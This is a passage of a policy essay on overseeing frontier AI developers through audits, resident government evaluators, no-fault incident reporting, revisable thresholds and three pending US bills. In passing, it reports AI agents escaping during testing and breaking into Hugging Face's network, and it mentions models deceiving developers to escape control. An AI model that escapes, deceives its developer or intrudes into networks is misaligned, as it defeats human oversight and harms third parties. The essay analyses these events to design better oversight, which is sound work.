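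## Remedies in government and independent oversight

Anthropic's threshold depends on the company's own expectations, and Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time. A government can make such promises binding and send inspectors to check that they are kept. But officials are prone to many of the same errors as companies, so outside remedies have to guard against mistakes by both.

### Independent audits

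An audit is mainly a remedy for selective evidence, like the test results that Boeing's staff knew about and the FAA didn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders use non-public information to verify what a developer says about safety and security. It warns that an accurate audit of one system can still give a false picture of the company. An auditor might approve the main chatbot while staff use a riskier model with wider permissions, or approve an agent a week before engineers give it a new tool. Auditors should therefore examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing power and who makes its safety decisions.

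Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through its ordinary interface, and a little internal information | Yes |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the systems' inner workings, samples of training logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | The researchers expected it by mid-2026 |
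| AAL-3 | Years | All models in full, and any area that worries the auditor | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to rule out serious deception | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. Both can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that lies.

In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose a damning report would cost an auditor its client with probability *q*, and the client's future fees are worth *F*. If someone exposes a false report with probability *c*, and exposure costs the auditor *L*, then honesty pays only if:

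$$c \times L > q \times F$$

With $25 million in future fees and a 40% chance of losing them, an honest report costs the auditor $10 million on average. If only one false report in ten comes to light, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $100 million to outweigh that loss, which may be more than a small auditing firm is worth. If a public body chooses and pays the auditor, the chance of losing the fees, *q*, falls to zero and a modest penalty is enough.

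The best test of this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on 473 of them in 2013. For a random selection of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI company's safety culture.

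Brundage and colleagues say researchers should urgently explore other ways to pay auditors. Barkett and colleagues go further and want evaluators to take no money from the organisations they assess. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor more in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. Several of the researchers work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, though an auditor of auditors would also subject them to more scrutiny.

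The shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem than their fees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise if the auditing industry grows faster than its standards, and a deadline a few weeks away makes that more likely.

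### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year will miss a safety norm that weakens between visits. According to Targeted News Service, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would instead station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue more broadly for continuing evaluation over one-off tests.

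The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at American nuclear plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every site after Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The commission's own review concluded that it had failed to put together information it already had, an example of structural secrecy inside the regulator.

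Large banks have resident examiners too. About 65 of them were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a few of its traders in London lost $6.2 billion. Residents can miss things, but these failures don't show what would have happened at the same plant or bank if it had no residents.

The usual objection to residents is that they come to share their hosts' views. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and heard that examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised. Better evidence comes from the many American banks that alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of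 a job in banking. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy.

If that is right, an examiner's leniency depends a good deal on which agency employs them, and a ban on taking industry jobs would leave much of the problem unsolved. Having two agencies take turns examining a company might do more, because each would see what the other had let pass. The nuclear regulator also limits inspectors to seven years at one site. Seven years is far too long in AI, but an evaluator who leaves after six months will barely have learned how the company works.

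Staffing could decide whether the scheme works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as the government evaluator's capacity. Suppose five companies each want to release six models a year, and a government team needs four weeks to test each model. Two teams, each working 48 weeks a year, could test 24 of the 30. After a year, six models would be in the queue, and a newly finished one would wait three months for its turn. Companies would press for quicker tests, and officials would find it hard to refuse. A third team would remove the queue. The institute notes that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

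### Accident investigators and no-fault reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a programme to collect such reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the job the next year. NASA's staff remove names from the reports and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. People have sent in more than two million reports.

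The aviation reporting system has certainly revealed hazards, but nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented. Because reports are voluntary, a rise in their number can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are more willing to report problems. Flying also became much safer for other reasons in the same decades.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can't write regulations or fine anyone, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and it says recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure counts easy and hard changes alike, and we can't tell from it what would have happened without the board. In September 2019, a year before the House committee's report, the board criticised the assumptions made about pilots' reactions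 in developing the 737 MAX.

Barkett and colleagues want a similar board for AI. Its biggest advantage would be the power to decide what to investigate. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the week of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas a board would have started with the warnings in May. But the board would have to rely on the company for logs, while crash investigators can examine wreckage without relying on the manufacturer to provide it. It would also have to withhold some details, because a full account of how an agent broke into a network might help the next attacker.

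Some duties to report AI incidents already exist:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
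| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and California's rule didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in because nobody was hurt. Federal drafts have moved away from requiring harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft in Congress didn't require actual harm, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, restores those cases and also covers loss of control, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That bill would probably have covered the break-in.

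None of these measures provides no-fault reporting. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report to the Commerce official who also writes the rules, and the state attorneys general who enforce the penalties could ask for copies. Pilots distrusted much the same arrangement in 1975. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub, which could take the role NASA has in aviation reporting if it also protected people who report their own mistakes. An engineer who notices that a test was accidentally connected to the internet could then report it without asking the company's lawyers. Because a firm with something to hide won't volunteer it, companies would still need a separate duty to report serious incidents.

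### Rules that change with the technology

Compute thresholds become less useful as algorithms improve, so someone has to be able to revise them. American bills have differed on how much of this power to give an agency. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would let officials propose a new definition of advanced AI, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution. A June 2026 draft would have let the Commerce Department update key definitions by itself, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

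The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed the department to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. That protects smaller companies from an agency that wants more to regulate, but it does nothing about dangerous models that fall below the thresholds.

Thresholds tend to move in the direction industry prefers. After the 2008 crisis, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, though it let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to some banks below it. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Fed concluded in its own review that the looser regime had impeded effective supervision. Bad management and a run on deposits were more direct causes of the failure.

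Lawmakers can also set a date for review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed the deadline and acted only after someone sued. An expiry date is harder to ignore, but it can remove a rule that still has broad support. In July 2023, the US programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because Congress didn't renew it in time.

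A rule can instead take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a line, which leaves officials less room to delay. Since 1991, American bank regulators have had to restrict what a bank does when its capital falls below set levels. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that these rules hadn't prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital falls only after a bank is in trouble. A rule triggered by an AI model's test results would have the same weakness if the company ran the tests after it had started using the model. A rule that also covered expected changes, as Anthropic's threshold does, would avoid this.

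Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments should stop trying to write the detailed rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets. This could help where officials lack expertise or keep applying old categories, because a private regulator could replace its tests without waiting for a new law.

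The idea has support in Washington. In Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI policy group, praises the FRONTIER Act and calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But outcomes are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A private regulator that tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and with that record the government would have no reason to withdraw its licence.

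Competition among private regulators could also reward leniency. Before 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The AI market would be worse in one respect, because it has only about five large customers, and a private regulator that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its business. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Those reports might expose the problem, but Congress would have to act to fix it.

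### Forecasts and emergency plans

A forecasting unit is meant to correct expectations that lag behind AI progress. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends that governments combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. One House bill would be a first step towards this. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to track how well AI can do AI research by itself.

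A forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market in which analysts forecast world events. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed officials about it and found that bureaucratic obstacles had kept it out of ordinary intelligence work.

Exercises have a similar record. In October 2016, British officials spent three days rehearsing a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. By June 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading, departments had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The Covid inquiry also found that planners had concentrated too heavily on flu, a mistake that a flu exercise couldn't correct.

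Both cases suggest tying a forecast to a decision in advance, though two cases don't show that officials always ignore foresight. For instance, a government could commit to making grid operators test their manual controls within two months if its panel put the chance of an AI agent disabling a regional power grid within a year above 10%. If the panel was wrong, the operators would have run one unnecessary drill. The same approach would be much riskier for expensive measures like a ban on new models, because forecasters who expect trouble could trigger them with a number that nobody can check.

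An emergency plan should also cover the side effects of acting. For example, before a government orders a company to switch off a model, someone needs to know which hospitals rely on it.

### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

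| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What developers face | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each advanced model's release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Mechanism it answers best | Selective evidence | Burden of proof on those who urge caution | Gradual drift, and risks before release |
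| Main weakness | Verifiers may depend on their clients | Delay, including for harmless models | Most measures start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act fits the incidents of 2026 best, because OpenAI's agents escaped during tests, before any release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would change the incentives of a company that understands a danger but finds it cheaper to ignore. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching a regime's other duties, but that it is also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

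The draft is also the only one of the three that deals directly with AI that speeds up AI research. Under it, CAISI could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An agency that misjudged the danger could therefore hold back a whole industry, and a government could use the same power against a company it disliked.

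The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law can limit such power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, a rule that might have prevented the improvised use of export controls in June. An order based on a false alarm would still do harm, but it would expire by default. The drawback is that an order might also expire while a real danger remained.

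In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act's licensing system would put the burden of proof on the developer, but would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the law would not take effect for 18 months. If AI kept improving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old rate. Some delay is unavoidable because the government must first hire evaluators. It could shorten the gap by starting with incident reports, which need far fewer staff. The bill's sponsors were still asking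 for comments in November, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Waiting for a crisis

None of these bills is law, and some people doubt that any will pass without a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Centre for Future Generations fears that cooperation between countries may also depend on a crisis, because rivals don't trust each other and can't easily verify what happens inside a data centre.

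At the national level, 2026 offers some support for this view. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the House were due to introduce a bill to let the government shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, but according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it grew out of a draft written seven weeks earlier, before the break-in. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. A convincing demonstration can evidently get politicians to write bills, though it hasn't yet got Congress to pass one, while the EU passed its AI Act without a disaster.

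Don Beyer, another sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says "We cannot wait for disaster to strike" (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, 2026). But even someone who expects Congress to wait has good reason to prepare now. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Departments had neglected most of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, but officials had drafted a pandemic flu bill after the exercise, and that draft allowed ministers to move quickly.

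Companies can prepare drafts too. In October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that it could forestall stronger rules. In a crisis, legislators have little time to compare texts, so a company whose bill is ready could end up writing the law. Public officials and independent groups need their own drafts, and should publish them early enough for critics to find the faults.

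Some preparations are cheap enough to be worth making even if the chance of a serious accident is small. One is a standing team of investigators with the legal power to make a company preserve its records. If a company deleted its agents' detailed logs after 90 days, and Congress took six months to create an investigation board after an accident, the logs from the accident would be gone before the board first met.
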